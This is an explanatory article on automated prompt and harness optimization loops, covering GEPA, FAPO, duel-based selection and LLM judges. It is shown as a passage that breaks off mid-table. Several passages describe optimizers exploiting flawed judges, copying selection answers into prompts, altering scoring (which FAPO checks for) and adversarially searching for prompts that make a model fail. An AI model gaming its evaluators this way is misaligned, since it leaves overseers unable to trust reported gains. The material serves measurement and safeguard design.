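# Self-improving LLM pipelines: optimizer, target and judge models, and the human-checked held-out set

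## The loop, its three models and its three sets of data

A self-improving LLM pipeline is software around a large language model (LLM) that a language model automatically rewrites to raise a score. The model doing the rewriting can be a different one or the same one in a second role. The *pipeline*, which researchers often call a *harness*, consists of the prompts (the model's written instructions), the worked examples, the tools the model can call, and the code that connects them. The rewriting changes only this text and code, not the models' weights, which are the numbers set during training.

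Engineers long did this work by hand, reading through failures, guessing at causes and editing the prompt. In *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) describe the move from this manual work to programs that search for better prompts, and then to systems that also rewrite the code in which the model runs. The effort can be worthwhile because the same model does much better in one pipeline than in another. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) ran one model on a set of command-line tasks. It scored 24% in a simple starting harness and 61% in the best of five ready-made ones.

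### The three models

A company might use such a pipeline to answer its customers' emails. The *target model* runs the pipeline. It reads an email, looks up the order and writes a reply. The *judge* reads the email and the reply, and passes or fails the reply against written criteria. The *optimizer* reads the failed replies and the judge's reasons, then edits the pipeline. It might add an instruction to look up the delivery date before promising a refund.

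*Self-Evolving Agents* (Kwatra, Maguranis et al., 2025), a tutorial from OpenAI and the consultancy Bain, describes a small loop of this kind, built to summarize sections of a drug-approval filing. The target model, GPT-5, started with a two-sentence prompt that asked for a summary. The judge, GPT-4.1, scored each summary from 0 to 1 for how well it preserved the technical facts. Three mechanical checks also scored it for exact chemical names, a length near 100 words and similarity to the source text. Whenever the combined result fell short, the optimizer received the old prompt, the summary and the feedback, and wrote a new prompt. After five rewrites, the prompt included an instruction not to summarize.

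A short program can replace the language model as judge when a task has a known answer or a test that a computer can run. Ursekar and colleagues use this kind of scoring, as do Hu and Tang (2026) in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Their experiments provide good evidence about search and luck, but little about what happens when the scorer itself judges quality poorly.

### The loop

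In its smallest form the procedure looks like this:

```
incumbent = starting pipeline
best      = judge score of the incumbent on the selection set

repeat until the budget runs out:
    run        the incumbent on items from the feedback set
    score      each output with the judge
    diagnose   the failures (optimizer reads inputs, outputs, verdicts)
    propose    a candidate (optimizer edits prompts, examples, tools or code)
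    re-score   the candidate on the selection set
    if the candidate's judge score > best:
        keep it:    incumbent = candidate
                    best      = the candidate's judge score
    else:
        discard it

after the loop has ended:
    people check the starting pipeline and the final incumbent
    on the human-checked set
```

The *incumbent* is the version in use, and a *candidate* is a proposed replacement. The *judge score* is the share of outputs that the judge passes, or the average mark if the judge gives marks.

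The comparison after "if" is the *acceptance rule*, which differs between loops. Hu and Tang's basic loop generates four rewrites per round and adopts the best one if it beats the incumbent by any margin. *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule, scoring each candidate on two groups of tasks and accepting it only if it gains on at least one and loses on neither. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on loops for contract review and code assessment, describes a rule that keeps a change that has passed other checks if the pass rate does not fall. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single incumbent with a pool of candidates.

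A loop has to score the candidate and the incumbent on the same items, whatever rule it uses to choose between them. The tutorial loop of Kwatra and colleagues doesn't do this. It works through the filing one section at a time, so it scores different versions of the prompt on different sections, and it ranks the versions by their total score. In the printed run, the starting prompt averaged 0.805 on one section. Version 5 averaged 0.802 on three sections and ranked first because it had three scores to add up. These scores don't show whether version 5 is better than the two-sentence prompt it replaced.

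### What "self-improving" means

These pipelines are self-improving only in a limited sense. The target model itself does not change, and without the new prompt it performs as it did before. The improvements are in text and code, which a person can read and can undo by restoring an older version. When Zhang and colleagues ran their loop with the model MiniMax M2.5 on command-line tasks, one change the loop kept was an instruction to create a first version of the required output file as early as possible. Another warned the model, after 50 tool messages, that it seemed stuck.

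"Self" is accurate in a stricter sense when one model fills two roles. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the model that performs the tasks also proposes the edits, as it does in most of Hu and Tang's runs. Shah and Kathrotia note that this is convenient because nobody has to maintain a second model, but they hold that a small or specialized target model needs a separate optimizer. The roles remain separate even when they share a model, because the call that replies to a customer and the call that edits the prompt receive different instructions and different information. Most of the safeguards around a loop control what information each call receives.

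### The three sets of data

A loop needs example inputs for three purposes, and they should be three separate sets.

| Set | Purpose | What the optimizer may see |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback set | Supplies failures to diagnose | Inputs, outputs, verdicts and reasons |
| Selection set | Decides whether a candidate replaces the incumbent | The overall score at most |
| Human-checked set | Measures the real gain | Nothing |

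Ursekar and colleagues separate their sets this way. Their optimizer receives the inputs, the outcomes and a step-by-step record of every run for the development cases, but only one overall number for the validation cases. It can't access the test cases until it has named its final candidate. They are not on the machine where it works, so it can't read them early even if it ignores instructions. Their task about office documents has 49 development cases, 98 validation cases and 99 test cases.

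The selection items are hidden from the optimizer because an optimizer that reads an item can write the answer into the prompt, and the score on that item then measures copying. Hiding them also keeps two effects of the selection set's size separate. In their exploratory runs, Hu and Tang drew the failures they showed the optimizer from the selection set itself, so a larger set gave both a better measurement and more varied failures to learn from, and they could not tell the two effects apart. For their main study, they drew the failures from a separate pool of 256 items, selected on 16, 64 or 256 others, and kept another 600 out of both the failure pool and the selection set.

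In practice, people often don't keep the training and validation sets separate. When Kwatra and colleagues try out GEPA, their code takes the first tenth of the training items as a validation set but also leaves them in the training set, although the text around the code describes two different datasets.

A set called "held-out" may still be used for selection. Zhang and colleagues use that name for one of their two groups of tasks, which the optimizer never sees. But every candidate has to pass the acceptance rule on that group, which makes it a selection set. MiniMax M2.5 rose from 40.5% to 61.9% on those command-line tasks. Because the rule rejects any candidate that scores lower there, the score could hardly have fallen, and the rule may account for some of the rise. The two percentages are not enough to determine how much.

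The items in a human-checked set are not used to propose or select changes, and people have decided or verified their outcomes. Many projects meet only one of these two conditions. Ursekar and colleagues' test cases meet the first, but the benchmarks' own programs score them. Wahi set aside 19 of the 100 cases in his largest suite, on edits to contracts, and saw only their pass rate during a run, but an LLM judge graded them like the rest. In *Better Harness*, an account from the software company LangChain, Trivedy pairs 14 held-out cases with human review, but the reviewers mainly read the proposed changes. This is useful for catching instructions that fit only the cases the optimizer saw, but it does not grade what the pipeline produces.

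### A rise from 66% to 84%

Suppose the company with the customer emails has collected 1,000 real messages as inputs. The starting pipeline writes a reply to each one, and the judge passes 660 of the replies, a judge score of 66%. After the loop has run, the judge passes 840 of the final version's 1,000 replies, or 84%.

The rise of 18 points shows that the judge passes more of the new replies than of the old ones on these messages. But the company cares about the *true pass rate*, which is the share of replies that competent support staff would pass across the full range of messages customers send. Two formulas show the difference.

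> true pass rate of pipeline c = E[ r(c, x) ]
>
> judge score of pipeline c = (1/n) · Σ j(c, xᵢ)

Here r(c, x) is 1 if competent people would pass the pipeline's output on input x and 0 if they would not, and E is the average over all real inputs. The judge's verdict j(c, x) is likewise 1 or 0, and the sum runs over the n items that someone happened to collect. To find the true gain the company would need the upper quantity for both versions. It has the lower one, and the number can mislead in three separate ways:

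- The judge is wrong: j differs from r, and the new version may simply produce more of the replies that the judge passes and a person would not.
- The winner was lucky: when the loop compares many candidates on few items, the one with the highest score probably owes some of it to the particular items.
- The human labels are wrong: people's recorded verdicts, which ought to reveal r, contain mistakes of their own, and the check inherits them.

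Each of these problems needs its own remedy. The effect of luck shrinks with more items, and on average it drops out of the reported gain when both versions are tested on fresh ones. But even a thousand fresh messages won't correct the judge's errors if the same judge scores them. If the judge is wrong, the company needs people to grade outputs. If the labels are wrong, it needs to recheck them, because collecting more labels under the same confused instructions would only make it more confident in a wrong answer.

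Hu and Tang call one part of the problem the *overstatement*, which is the gain the loop reports minus the gain on items it never used. In their experiments, the same fixed program scores both sets of items, so the difference measures only luck. The company's judge is a language model, so if people grade the unused items, the overstatement also includes the judge's errors. The two percentages are compatible with a true gain of 18 points, a gain of 5, or a loss.

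### Fixed answers and open-ended output

How much work the human check takes depends on what the pipeline produces. If it only sorts emails into refunds, deliveries and complaints, each email has a right answer. A person can write that answer down once, and a program can compare it with the output of every later version without further human work. Banking77, one of Hu and Tang's tasks, similarly asks a model to sort bank customers' questions by intent. They had 600 labeled items per task and in one setting scored up to 152 candidates on them, which makes about 91,000 outputs that no person had to read. Reusing the items this way does not harm the measurement as long as the results never influence which candidates are chosen.

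A grade for a written reply, however, applies only to that reply. The next version of the pipeline writes a different reply to the same email, so people have to grade again. In the manual route in Kwatra and colleagues' tutorial, people rate the summaries, the platform writes a new prompt, and the target model produces new summaries for people to rate. This repeats until more than 80% get a good rating. With about 70 sections in the filing, five versions would mean reading some 350 summaries.

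Many real tasks mix the two kinds. For each clause, the contract reviewers whose work Wahi used recorded a yes or no on whether it broke the rules, the passage at fault, and a written reason. A program can check any new output against the yes or no and, more crudely, against the passage by counting shared words. The reason is open-ended, because two good explanations of the same fault may share hardly any words, and Wahi used a language model to compare the reasons. For tasks with wholly free-form output, he wrote down what a good answer had to do in each case. Those criteria can be reused from version to version, but each new output has to be judged against them afresh.

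The support company can use the same division. Staff can record once whether each customer is owed a refund, but the tone and clarity of every new reply have to be assessed afresh. At three minutes a reply, reading all 1,000 takes 50 hours, so a loop that tried 20 candidates would require 1,000 hours. The loop therefore uses a judge model to do this reading. People only need to read replies from the starting and final versions, which would still take 100 hours if they read them all.

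## How the optimizer finds and writes changes

An optimizer's proposals depend on the information it is given. The earliest methods gave it little more than correct answers. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) gave a language model a few inputs with their correct outputs and asked it to infer the instruction. Their method, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), ran each inferred instruction on the target model and kept the one with the best score. Its instructions matched or beat human-written ones on 24 short language tasks. The optimizer was never shown how an instruction had failed, and asking it for variations on the best instructions brought little improvement.

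A year later, in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) gave the optimizer examples of the prompt's mistakes. Their method, ProTeGi, calls the optimizer twice. In the first call, the optimizer reads the current prompt and four items that prompt got wrong, and describes what in the prompt may have caused the errors. In the second, it edits the prompt to remove those faults. The paper calls the description a "gradient", after the numerical signal used to adjust a model's weights in training. ProTeGi also carries the four best prompts into each new round instead of one, a technique called beam search. On three classification tasks, this scored 0.03 to 0.04 higher than following a single prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. But each published score is the highest test score among the prompts left at the end, which may by itself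 favor a search that ends with four.

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead gives the optimizer earlier prompts with their scores, sorted from worst to best, and a few examples of the task. The method, OPRO, leaves the optimizer to infer what the high-scoring prompts have in common. On school math problems, the best prompt it found for the model PaLM 2-L was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." It scored 80.2%, against 71.8% for the well-known "Let's think step by step." A longer step-by-step instruction from Zhou and colleagues scored only 58.8%, so a history of scores can show the optimizer differences that are hard to predict from the wording.

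These three methods improve one prompt at a time, whereas many pipelines chain several model calls. *DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) lets engineers write the pipeline as a program and leave the prompts to a compiler. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, an optimizer for such programs, whose later version MIPROv2 became a common baseline. MIPRO runs the pipeline on training inputs and keeps the intermediate outputs of successful runs as worked examples for each step. The optimizer model then writes several instructions for each step, based on these examples, summaries of the data and the program, and earlier prompts with their scores. A statistical model uses the scores so far to choose which combination of instructions and examples to try next. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues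 acknowledge that this search only recombines a fixed set of proposals, so its results can't be used to improve the wording.

*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi et al., 2024) instead passes written criticism backwards through the pipeline. One call criticizes the final output. The next reads that criticism together with the text that led to the output, and explains how to improve that text. A last call makes the edit. *PersonaAgent* (2025), a paper on personalized assistants that builds on the method, gives the prompts for these calls.

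### GEPA, step by step

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, combines written diagnosis with a pool of candidates. Agrawal and colleagues state the problem as a formula, which for fixed model weights comes to this:

> Π* = argmax over Π of E[ μ( Φ(x; Π), m ) ], using at most B rollouts

Here Φ is the pipeline, Π is its set of prompts, and x is an input. The letter m is the information needed to grade the output, such as a correct answer or a list of requirements. The score μ runs from 0 to 1, and E is again the average over all real inputs. A rollout is one run of the pipeline on one item, including the scoring, and B is the user's limit on the number of rollouts.

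GEPA uses the average on the selection set in place of E. The procedure is as follows:

1. Score the starting pipeline on the selection set, and store the score for each item separately.
2. Pick a parent from the pool of candidates, and pick one of its prompts to edit, taking the steps of the pipeline in turn.
3. Run the parent on a minibatch, which is three items drawn at random from the feedback set. Record the full trace of each run, including reasoning and tool calls, and collect a score and written feedback.
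4. Give the optimizer the current prompt, the traces, the scores and the feedback, and have it write a new prompt. Agrawal and colleagues call this step reflection.
5. Run the new version on the same three items, and discard it unless its average is higher than the parent's.
6. Score a surviving version on the whole selection set and add it to the pool, even if its average there is below its parent's.
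7. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out, then return the candidate with the highest average on the selection set.

The written feedback usually comes from the scoring program. For example, when the task is to find several Wikipedia articles, the program lists which ones the pipeline has found and which are still missing. When the task is to follow detailed instructions, it lists which ones the answer followed and which it broke. Feedback can also come from people's comments. If a judge model writes the feedback, the optimizer also learns what that judge favors.

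The reflection prompt contains instructions for the optimizer to describe the task in detail, including specialist facts that the target model may not have later, and to include any strategy that worked. One of the test pipelines answers questions by searching Wikipedia twice. The prompt for its second search began as a single line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA's version for GPT-4.1 Mini fills most of a page. It includes an explanation that the first search often covers only one of the things in the question, and an instruction to search next for what is missing instead of rephrasing the question. In its example, the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the recommended second search is "Madeira archipelago population in 2011". That example probably comes from an item in the feedback set.

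The test in step 5 is weak because it uses only three items. If the pipeline passed each item at random half the time, a rewrite that changed nothing would still beat the old score about a third of the time. The test is useful because it takes few rollouts. With 300 selection items, a rejected candidate uses six rollouts and an accepted one uses 306. GEPA used 6,871 rollouts on the Wikipedia questions with the small open model Qwen3 8B, so it can't have accepted more than 21 candidates there. It uses most of its rollouts to choose between prompts and only a small share to learn how to write them.

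### How GEPA picks the next parent

The simplest search always edits the candidate with the best average. Agrawal and colleagues found that this tends to get stuck, because after one good idea the optimizer spends the rest of the budget on refinements that don't help. GEPA's sampling rule also gives a chance to candidates that do well on items where others fail. Suppose the pool holds three prompts, scored on four selection items:

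| Prompt | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Average | Items with the top score | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% | 1 | 0.2 |

For each item, GEPA records which prompts scored highest. Prompt A has the top score on items 1 and 2, B on items 2 and 3, and C on item 4. GEPA picks a prompt to edit in proportion to its number of top scores, so A and B each have a 2/5 chance and C has a 1/5 chance. A greedy search would never pick C, because its average score is half that of the others. Yet C may contain the only instruction that works on item 4, perhaps a rule for emails that ask about two orders. Editing C gives the optimizer a chance to combine that rule with better handling of the other items.

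Before counting each prompt's top scores, GEPA removes every prompt that another one dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good on every item and better on at least one. A fourth prompt that passed only item 2 would tie for the top score on that item, but GEPA would remove it because A passes both item 1 and item 2. The remaining prompts form the Pareto front. If every prompt fails an item, they all tie for the top score on it. Adding a fifth item that every prompt fails would move the chances in the example closer together, to 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25.

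The rule doesn't account for chance in the scores. C's one success could be luck, in which case GEPA would use a fifth of its attempts on a worse prompt. In experiments on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, Pareto sampling still raised the average the most, from about 49% to 61%, compared with 55% when the search always edited the best candidate and 54% with a beam of four.

GEPA can also merge two candidates with a common ancestor if they have improved different prompts in the pipeline, taking the better version of each prompt. Merging raised the six-task average for GPT-4.1 Mini from 65.2% to 66.4% but lowered it for Qwen3 8B from 54.9% to 52.4%. Agrawal and colleagues suspect Qwen3 8B needed a different merging schedule, but did not test one.

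### What GEPA achieved

Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six tasks. HotpotQA questions require information from several Wikipedia articles, and HoVer requires finding the articles needed to check a claim. IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as using a word at least three times. In PUPA, the pipeline passes a private request to an outside model, and the score combines answer quality with how little personal information leaks. AIME and LiveBench-Math are sets of math problems. They compared GEPA with MIPROv2 and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that changes the model's weights. The scores below, in percent, come from test items that the optimizers did not use.

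| Task | Qwen3 8B: start | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GPT-4.1 Mini: start | MIPROv2 | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 38.0 | 58.0 | 69.0 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 47.8 | 49.2 | 52.7 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 94.5 |
| AIME | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 59.3 |
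| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 58.2 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 65.2 |

GEPA's average gain is at least roughly double MIPROv2's on both models, with nearly the same number of rollouts. Its gains on HotpotQA are far too large to be due to chance, since a score on 300 test items has a standard error of under three points. But on IFBench with Qwen3 8B, it gained only 1.7 points, which is less than that error. On AIME, changing the weights worked better than changing the prompt.

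GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task, and GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. The abstract's claim of up to 35 times fewer rollouts counts only those GEPA needed to reach its best prompt, which was 678 on IFBench. The whole IFBench run took 3,593, about a seventh of GRPO's number. That is still a large reduction, but a user who doesn't know in advance when the best prompt will appear has to complete the whole run.

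Some of GEPA's lead over MIPROv2 may come from better information rather than a better search. GEPA gets feedback on which articles are missing or which instructions the answer broke, while MIPROv2 works mainly from overall scores. But the feedback alone doesn't explain GEPA's result. Agrawal and colleagues gave TextGrad the same feedback, as far as its design allowed, and it averaged 59.1% on GPT-4.1 Mini, about the same as MIPROv2 and six points below GEPA.

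Prompts that GEPA developed with Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score from 53.0% to 62.0%, a larger gain than MIPROv2 achieved by optimizing prompts on GPT-4.1 Mini directly. This suggests that much of what the optimizer writes is knowledge about the task, which any capable model can use.

In another experiment, Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, so that GEPA searched for instructions that made the model fail while still describing the task correctly. The prompt it found mixed the request with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. GPT-5 Mini's success rate on AIME fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer. The score was the only part of the procedure that determined which changes counted as improvements.

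### FAPO: tracing a failure to its step

GEPA rewrites prompts but doesn't change the pipeline's steps. If a search step never finds the right article, better wording in the final prompt won't supply it. *FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Cisco and Yale, uses Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code as the optimizer and lets it change both the prompts and the steps.

FAPO records the output of every step and then tries to find where each failure began. Simple rules make the first pass:

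- For a search step, FAPO measures how many words of the question appear in the retrieved text, and rates the search as a hit, a partial hit or a miss.
- If a step returned nothing, FAPO treats later errors as consequences of that gap.
- If the final answer contains the expected answer plus extra words, FAPO classes it as a formatting failure.
- If none of the rules applies, FAPO blames the last step and marks the diagnosis as uncertain.

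A language model then examines the failures in more depth, groups them, and labels each group as something a prompt could fix or as a fault in the pipeline's structure. The optimizer tries prompt edits first. It changes settings, such as how many documents to retrieve, or adds new steps only if prompt edits have stopped helping, the diagnosis points to the structure, and the user's rules allow it. A separate agent checks every proposal for leaked test data and changes to the scoring before FAPO runs it.

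On HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 Mini, the diagnosis listed 13 wordy answers, 8 refusals to answer and 17 wrong answers. The optimizer first added an instruction to be brief, and the selection score rose from 39.2% to 65.7%. A second instruction, to always give an answer, raised it to 70.3%. FAPO then attributed the remaining failures to the search steps. The scorer on this task accepts only an exact match, so much of the gain came from putting answers the pipeline already had into the required form. The 13 wordy answers, out of 150 development cases, would account for only about 9 of the 26 points gained from the brevity instruction, so either the diagnosis covered only some of the failures or the instruction also fixed many that the diagnosis had attributed to other causes.

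Kassianik and colleagues compared FAPO with GEPA on the same six benchmarks, using three target models and running each combination three times, whereas Agrawal and colleagues had published single runs. FAPO scored higher in 15 of 18 comparisons and led by 14.1 points on average across all 18. Most of that lead comes from HoVer and IFBench, the two benchmarks where FAPO changed the pipeline's structure, and where it led by 33.8 points on average. On HoVer it extended the search from three rounds to four or five, and on IFBench it added ordinary code that forces the answer to meet the stated constraints. In the 12 comparisons where FAPO changed only prompts, its average lead works out to 4.3 points. GEPA was ahead in all three AIME comparisons, though by margins within the noise.

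The large gains show the benefit of allowing more kinds of changes, but they aren't evidence that FAPO searches better, because GEPA couldn't add steps. FAPO's smaller lead when both changed only prompts is better evidence, though the comparison may not have been equal. Kassianik and colleagues capped FAPO at 50 versions or 10 rounds, while GEPA's budget counts rollouts, so the two searches may have used different amounts of compute. They also describe their GEPA runs as using "MIPROv2-Heavy evolutionary search", which combines the names of two different optimizers. The IFBench scorer checks only whether an answer meets the constraints, so the score would not drop if the added code damaged the answer to meet one.

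Structural changes also made the results less predictable. On IFBench with the model Gemma 3 12B, FAPO averaged 62.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.8 points across the three runs. Kassianik and colleagues explain that some runs find the useful new step, while others only edit the prompts. A single run of the loop could have either outcome.

A further test allowed only prompt edits, for the task of assigning descriptions of software vulnerabilities to one of 263 standard classes of weakness. GPT-5's best prompt grew from 4 lines to 23, mostly rules about which of two similar classes the US vulnerability database tends to use. Its accuracy rose from 72.1% to 76.1% on the 827 test cases. A small security model from Cisco improved more, from 63.9% to 71.0%. Its best prompt had only two lines, because extra rules had made it stray from the answer format. GEPA's prompts transferred well from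 a small model to a larger one, but these results suggest that a long list of rules may not transfer from a large model to a smaller one.

### The Prompt Duel Optimizer: choosing without labels

*Fully Automated Prompt Optimization*, Cisco Foundation AI's web page introducing FAPO, describes a set of inputs paired with expected outputs as the only thing the user must supply. Many projects start without such a set. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta and Pennsylvania State University, describes a search that doesn't need correct answers. A judge model compares the outputs of two prompts on the same input and picks the better one. The outputs are shown in random order because judges can favor whichever comes first.

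The aim is to find the prompt that beats the most others, where "beats" means winning more than half of the duels between the two. The difficulty is cost. Twenty prompts make 190 pairs, and 30 rounds of 25 duels would give each pair only about four duels if the optimizer spread them evenly. It therefore concentrates on the pairs whose outcome is still open and important, using a method called Double Thompson Sampling:

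1. For each prompt, count the opponents it could still plausibly beat, given its record and the uncertainty in it. Keep the prompts with the highest count.
2. For each of these, draw a random win rate against every opponent from the range its record allows. The prompt that beats the most opponents in this draw enters the duel.
3. Among the opponents it has not clearly beaten, make a second set of random draws, and choose the one with the best drawn chance of beating it.
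4. Let the judge decide the duel, and update the record.

The random draws keep a prompt under consideration after a few unlucky losses. If A has won 7 of 10 duels against B, the method draws A's win rate from a Beta(8, 4) distribution, a bell-like curve centered near two thirds. About one draw in nine falls below one half, and the method then treats B as the stronger prompt for that round. After 70 wins in 100 duels, a draw below one half would almost never happen.

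Duels only rank the prompts already in the pool, so the optimizer also has to write new ones. After rounds 10 and 20, it replaces the ten weakest prompts with ten variations on the top three, changing the wording or adding worked examples. With these variations, accuracy rose significantly on 8 of 16 reasoning tasks compared with a fixed pool. On a puzzle about who is lying, accuracy rose from 91.9% to 97.9%.

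Wu and colleagues tested the method on those 16 tasks with Llama 3.3 70B as optimizer, target model and judge. The tasks have right answers, but the search didn't use them. Among methods without labels, theirs was the most accurate on 13 tasks. Another of these methods, Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization (SPO), compares the current prompt with one revision on three examples and keeps the winner of a majority vote. SPO runs faster, but a few wrong verdicts can make it permanently discard the better prompt.

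The duels work better with a more accurate judge. When two prompts gave different answers to the lying puzzle, the Llama judge preferred the correct one 85% of the time. On a task about geometric shapes it did so only 59% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The winning prompt on that task reached 59.8% accuracy. When Wu and colleagues used labels only to choose the final prompt from the same pools of candidates, accuracy was 71.2%, so the optimizer had written better prompts that the judge failed to recognize. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, which picked the correct answer on the shapes task 87% of the time, the search found better prompts. The judge is needed only during the search, so a company can pay for a strong one and still run the finished prompt on a cheaper target model.

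The evidence is weaker for open-ended questions. On questions from a search engine, Llama 3.3 guided the search and graded the final answers, this time with reference answers. On questions asking for a description, it gave the new method's answers an average grade of 4.68 out of 5, against 4.50 for SPO's. Four judge models from other families regraded the same outputs and also gave the new method's answers higher grades, by 0.09 to 0.20 points. Ten volunteers then compared pairs of answers without knowing which method had produced them, and on average 87% of them agreed with Llama's ranking. They saw only 20 pairs, all chosen because Llama had given the two answers different grades.

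## How the judge produces a score, and how well it agrees with people

The judge in the Prompt Duel Optimizer only picks the better of two outputs. In most loops, the judge produces a score instead, because the acceptance rule needs a number for each candidate. The choice of method affects the result, since a model may make different mistakes when it compares outputs, rates them or checks them against a list.

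### Three forms of verdict

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) distinguishes three forms of evaluation by a judge model. In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two outputs or declares a tie. In direct assessment, it scores a single output on a fixed scale. In rubric-based evaluation, it checks a single output against a list of criteria and answers yes or no for each. The support company could ask its judge which of two replies is better, how helpful a reply is from 1 to 5, or whether a reply gives the correct delivery date.

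A yes-or-no criterion shows the optimizer exactly what failed, and a person can easily check the verdict. With a rating, the judge has to decide what separates a 3 from a 4. Comparing two replies avoids that problem, but one wins even if both are bad, so winning doesn't show that a reply is good enough to send.

In any of these forms, the judge may also receive a reference, such as a correct answer or a list of what a good answer contains. Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, describe a judge for an assistant that AstraZeneca's chemists use. The judge receives notes on what the answer should include, and rates qualities such as completeness as 0, 0.5 or 1. The summarization judge in Zhen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge through Active-Sampling-based Prompt Optimization*, works without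 a reference. It reads a text and its summary, and returns a number with no explanation. A judge with a reference needs to know less about the subject, but if it follows the reference closely, it may also fail a good answer that the reference's author didn't think of.

Judge models can make mistakes even when the criteria are clear. Pombal and colleagues gave 12 judge models criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas. The judges agreed with the program on 81% to 91% of these criteria.

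### A pairwise verdict at the keep-or-discard step

GEPA discards a rewritten prompt unless its average score on three items is higher than its parent's. *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces these scores with comparisons. For each of the three items, a judge reads the outputs from both prompts and picks the better one. The method keeps the rewritten prompt if it wins at least as many comparisons as its parent, so this step needs no correct answers or scoring program. The judge can also prefer one of two failing outputs, which a pass/fail scorer would treat as equal.

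Liu and colleagues tested six versions of the idea and recommend two. In Adaptive Focus, the judge compares either the final answers alone, the answers and their reasoning, or the overall quality. Every ten rounds, another model call reviews recent decisions and chooses which of these the judge should use. This version still uses scores on labeled validation items to choose which prompt to edit next. Soft Elo drops those scores too and gives each candidate a rating, as in chess. A new candidate starts at 1600 and plays against its parent and three random members of the pool:

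> expected result = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − candidate's rating) / 400))
>
> new rating = old rating + 32 · c · (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. The weight c is the average probability the target model gave to the words of its previous response, so ratings move less when those probabilities are low. When c is 1, beating an equally rated opponent adds 16 points.

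The comparison with ordinary GEPA covers four tasks and five setups of the target model, for 20 results in total. Liu and colleagues emphasize that the pairwise method matches or beats the scored one in all 20. But this count uses the best of the pairwise method's six versions for each result, and a user wouldn't know in advance which to pick. On its own, Adaptive Focus beat the scored method in 17 cases, by an average of 3.2 points across all 20. Soft Elo beat it in 12, and its average lead was only 0.6 points. Chance also has a large effect at this scale. Three runs of Soft Elo on HotpotQA with the same settings scored 57.6%, 68.4% and 61.2%.

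The procedure as a whole also needs labels. For every method, including Soft Elo, the published test score is for the prompt that did best on 12 to 30 labeled validation items. A project without labels would need another way to choose its final prompt.

In a more direct test of the verdict's form, on programs instead of prompts, the same judge either rated each program alone or compared it with its parent. Comparing gave a better final program in 8 of 10 cases and an equal one in another. However, the tasks' own scoring programs did better than the comparisons in 6 of the 10. This supports comparing over rating when a project has to rely on a judge, but a good scoring program is still worth having.

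When a judge compares two outputs, their order can decide the winner. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had judges from four open-weight model families compare each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped. The judges picked a different winner the second time in 55.4% of cases. Random guessing would give 50%, so these judges were often following the position. They are older models, and newer ones do better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order changed 32% of verdicts for a small Qwen3 model and 12% to 15% for several MiniMax models. The usual remedy is to run each comparison in both orders and count a reversal as a tie, which doubles the number of calls. With only three items at the keep-or-discard step, one reversed verdict can decide whether a candidate is kept.

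### Measuring agreement with people

To find out how good a judge is, people grade some of the same outputs and compare their verdicts with the judge's. Five measures are common:

> exact match = items with the same verdict / all items
>
> mean absolute error = average of |judge's score − people's score|
>
> Cohen's kappa = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)
>
> sensitivity = good outputs the judge passes / all good outputs
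>
> specificity = bad outputs the judge fails / all bad outputs

Mean absolute error is for numeric ratings, where being off by one point is better than being off by three. In the formula for kappa, Pₒ is the exact match rate. Pₑ is the match rate expected if the judge and the people each assigned passes and failures at random, in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

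Suppose the support company's staff and its judge both grade 200 replies:

| | Staff pass | Staff fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 180 | 12 | 192 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Total | 185 | 15 | 200 |

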